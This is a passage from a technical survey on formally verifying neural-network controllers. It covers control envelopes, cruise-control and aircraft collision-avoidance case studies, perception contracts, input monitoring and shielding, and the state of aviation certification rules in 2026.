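Because of the term 0.1 V(x), V must fall by about 10% per step. The small tolerance on the right is necessary because V can't fall any further at the target, but it slightly weakens the result. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that V ends up no higher than about 0.00001, so the system gets very close to the target but may not reach it.

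A falling V doesn't by itself keep the state inside the box. For example, if V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂², a step from (0, 1.9) to (10, 0) lowers V from 361 to 100 but leaves the checked box [−2, 2]². The engineer therefore has to choose a level c such that every state with V(x) ≤ c lies in the box. Here the largest such c is 4, which keeps x₁ within ±2 and x₂ within ±0.2. The guarantee holds for runs that start in the ellipse V(x) ≤ 4, which covers about 8% of the box.

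When the plant moves continuously, the condition applies to the rate of change of V, which involves multiplying the certificate network's derivatives by the equations of motion. As of 2024, according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, nobody had scaled this kind of check beyond simple linear controllers. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can now handle the derivatives as part of the computation graph and process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

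### Checking a network against proven rules

For some plants, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe, and a new certificate for each network would waste that work. A control envelope is a set of rules that lists the permitted actions in every state, together with a proof that any controller obeying the rules is safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse such proofs for neural networks. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

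1. Write the plant and the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs whose variables can also change according to differential equations. Prove in this logic that every run the envelope permits is safe. The proof uses an invariant set of states.
2. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. A method called ModelPlex does this automatically.
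3. Search the invariant set for a state in which the network's action breaks the formula.

The third step is a single-pass check. If a sound verifier finds no state in the invariant set where the network takes an action the envelope doesn't permit, the plant is safe under the network's control for unlimited time. The proof of this theorem is by induction. The run starts in the invariant set, so the envelope permits the network's first action. The envelope's own proof shows that a permitted action leads to another state in the invariant set, so the next action is also permitted, and so is every action after it.

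### The cruise-control example

The running example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when the follower is closing in. The network takes p and v as input and outputs the relative acceleration a, from −100 to 100, where 100 is full braking. It updates a at least once every T = 0.1 seconds. The example has no units, but in metres and seconds, full braking would be about ten times the acceleration due to gravity.

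With full braking of strength B = 100, the gap shrinks by another v²/(2B) before the cars stop approaching each other. Slightly simplified, the invariant set consists of the states in which the gap is larger than this braking distance:

p > v²/(2B)

The envelope permits three kinds of action:

- full braking, in any state
- a = 0, if the gap after T seconds still exceeds the braking distance: p + Tv > v²/(2B)
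- any other a, if p + Tv + ½T²a > (v + Ta)²/(2B) and the cars don't touch before the T seconds are over

Suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. The braking distance is 3.125, so the state is in the invariant set. With a = 0, the gap would shrink to 2.5 in 0.1 seconds, less than the braking distance, so a = 0 is outside the envelope. Solving the third rule for a gives a lower limit of about 21.6. The safe outputs in this state therefore run from about 21.6 to 100, and the range differs in other states.

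Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons for this task. Using their tool N3V, they found that about 3% of the network's inputs led to forbidden actions. One group of these inputs lay around the state just calculated, and a simulated run that passed through it ended in a crash. They retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed, and repeated this once. They then used N3V to prove the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1, where a backup controller can apply the brakes.

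This last check took 124 seconds, and the result holds for a trip of any length as long as the gap stays below 100 and v stays between −200 and 200. If the car in front pulls ahead by 100 or more, the proof no longer applies.

By comparison, four closed-loop tools from around 2022 were run on 0.009% of the same states. Only one produced a safety proof, and it took 711 seconds to cover a tenth of a second of driving. Closed-loop tools have improved since, but the car-following proofs in the 2026 competition still cover only five seconds.

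The rules contain squares and products of variables, which most single-pass tools can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues first replace each curve with straight pieces. For example, the braking distance is at most 12.5 for closing speeds up to 50, so any gap above 12.5 meets the first condition. An ordinary tool then searches for counterexamples to the simplified rules. Each one lies in a region where the ReLU network is affine, so N3V can replace the network with that affine formula and give the exact rules to a general solver. The resulting problem has only two unknowns, p and v, however large the network is. On the unsafe network, this step removed 1,889 regions that had only seemed to contain counterexamples.

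### Eight collision-avoidance networks

Teuber and colleagues also checked networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs. The envelope came from an earlier proof about vertical collision avoidance by Jeannin and colleagues. The check covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, between 6 and 40 seconds before the two would meet:

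| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
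| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

"Unsafe" here means that a network broke a rule of the envelope. This doesn't prove that a collision would follow, because a cautious envelope may also forbid harmless actions. But for each of the six networks, Teuber and colleagues give an encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. In one, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network's advisory changes to descend, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

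The two "safe" results are limited in scope. These networks still caused near collisions when the intruder was climbing or descending, and the check left out the advisory "clear of conflict". The system also switches networks whenever the advisory changes, so an aircraft that starts with one of the two safe networks may soon be following one of the six others.

### The price of an envelope

The method needs a plant model that is both simple enough for a proof and close enough to reality. The cruise-control model assumes that the front car never brakes. If it brakes as hard as the follower when the gap is 5 and the relative velocity v is −25, full braking by the follower no longer changes v, and the cars collide after 0.2 seconds. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case.

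Somebody also has to find the envelope. Clavière and colleagues object that networks lack a complete specification. An envelope partly answers this objection because it only has to separate safe actions from dangerous ones and can leave the choice among safe actions to training. Where nobody has proved an envelope, the objection still applies, and a closed-loop check may be the only option. For instance, the backward search that found collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype did not use an envelope.

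Network size also limits what can be verified. The aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that N3V had verified by 2024. Robustness checks have succeeded on far larger networks, but they cover only a small ball of inputs, while an envelope requires checking the whole invariant set.

### When other software acts on the output

Many networks only produce an estimate, such as a position from a camera image, and other software decides what to do with it. Engineers can divide the safety claim between the two with an assume-guarantee contract. The network has to keep its error within a bound δ for every input in X. The proof about the rest of the system assumes this bound and must hold for every error within it.

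In the scalar plant, suppose the controller sees only an estimate x + e, where e is the network's error, and moves the state by minus half the estimate:

x⁺ = x − (x + e)/2 = x/2 − e/2

If x lies in [−1, 1] and e is at most δ in size, the next state is at most ½ + δ/2 in size. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore invariant whenever δ ≤ 1, however the error changes from step to step. With a smaller bound, such as δ = 0.2, each step halves the distance from zero and adds at most 0.1, so the state ends up within about 0.2 of zero.

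The network's half of the contract is a single-pass check. For a camera, an engineer can use an image generator G(x, z), as in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, where z stands for everything that changes the view apart from the position x. The property to prove is

|N(G(x, z)) − x| ≤ δ for every x in [−1, 1] and every z in its box

The closed-loop proof then does not need to include the perception network, which may be much too large for it. If the engineers retrain the network, they repeat only this check. However, the closed-loop proof allows for sequences of errors that the real network may never make, so it can fail even when the system is safe.

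The contract covers only images that the generator can produce. Suppose the aircraft has settled within 0.2 of the centre line and then reaches a stretch of runway with a bright seam of tar beside the line. The network follows the seam, and its error is −1.5. Both proofs are still correct, but they don't limit this error because the image lies outside the input set. A single error of this size would move the state from 0.2 to 0.85, which is still safe. But the seam is also in the next image, and a second error of −1.5 moves the state to 1.175, outside the safe set. Errors caused by something in the scene tend to persist, so a calculation that treats them as independent from one image to the next is too optimistic.

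### What a proof adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop one way to build such an argument, using the example of a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Their approach is based on the Overarching Properties, which require that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that everything else the system does is harmless. A single-pass proof mainly helps to establish the second property.

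*Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), an April 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, describes the best-documented attempt to use such proofs in aviation certification. Its test case is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so the network doesn't control an aircraft. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's key certification objectives.

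Stability is another output-containment check, which requires each output to stay between two limits when the input varies slightly. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, applies it to networks that replace slower engineering models.

Robustness covers inputs that are more unusual. Collins Aerospace (2023) compares checks near the boundary of the operational design domain with the abnormal-input tests that engineers already run on conventional flight software. Another natural requirement for the bearing network is that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimated life, which is the monotonicity described earlier.

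These properties rule out erratic behaviour, but they don't show that an estimate is correct. A network that outputs "100 hours" for every bearing is stable, and it passes the monotonicity check because its estimate never rises. Only a comparison with bearings that have worn out would reveal the error. EASA's summary also says that the tools need further development before they can handle larger machine-learning models.

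### Where aviation rules stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, aviation had no finished standard for how much such a proof counts towards certification. In 2023, Collins Aerospace described formal methods as an "anticipated" means of compliance, and their status has changed little since.

EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper on AI. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The agency has since released Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and other techniques. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

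Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, a general framework for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

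The industry standard, which SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the cruise-control networks above, should follow in June 2027. Until then, a company that wants credit for a proof has to make its own case to the regulator.

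### Monitoring the inputs

Every proof in this section assumes that the inputs stay in the verified set, so the finished system should check this while it runs. If the set is a box of physical quantities, the system compares each reading with its lower and upper limits, which takes almost no computation.

Sensor readings can be wrong. If the verified set is [−1, 1] and the sensor may be off by 0.1, a reading of 0.95 could come from a true state of 1.05. To be certain the true state is in the set, the monitor has to raise the alarm for any reading outside [−0.9, 0.9].

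Images are much harder to monitor because a real photograph almost never matches a generated image exactly, so a strict monitor would raise the alarm constantly. An engineer could instead verify the network on small balls around the generated images and accept any photograph that falls in one of them. But finding the nearest generated image may take too long in a moving vehicle. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed for Audi's network is faster because it only compares neuron values in a late layer with the ranges recorded in training, but it can miss an unfamiliar image whose values fall within those ranges.

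An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe. In the cruise-control example, full braking is safe from every state in the invariant set, so an alarm raised while the state is in the set comes early enough. If the alarm comes after the state has left the set, braking may no longer prevent a crash.

The envelope can also be used to monitor the network's outputs. At each decision, a small program checks whether the network's action obeys the rules and brakes if it doesn't. This technique, called shielding, works for a network of any size and requires no proof about it. However, the program may intervene often, and nobody knows in advance when. A network that has passed the offline check never triggers the program within the verified range, at least if the network runs under the conditions assumed in the verification. Both methods need a correct plant model and accurate sensors.

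### What testing still has to establish

As with ACAS Xu, simulation can miss failures that a verifier finds. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 simulated steps without crashing. The verifier N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions led to trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's random wind hardly ever produced.

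Testing alone can't show that a system meets the failure rates required in aviation. Clavière and colleagues cite a typical requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, an operator would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Tests can check the assumptions of the proof. The cruise-control proof assumes a braking strength of 100. If a test on a wet road gives 60, the braking distance at a closing speed of 25 is 5.2 instead of 3.125, and the state with a gap of 5 is no longer safe. No analysis of the network could reveal this. Engineers also have to test how long the computer takes to react, how far off the sensors can be, and whether the backup controller takes over when the monitor raises the alarm.

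Engineers also have to test the network on recorded data to show that it does its job on the inputs it will meet in service. MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning, studied robustness, whether training data represent real operation, and whether performance carries over to new data. Engineers usually use statistics to assess whether performance carries over, though Clavière describes a formal method from Collins Aerospace in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. Whether the data represent real operation depends on how they were collected. If every recording of a runway comes from dry days, neither a proof nor a test on those recordings shows how the network will behave in the rain.
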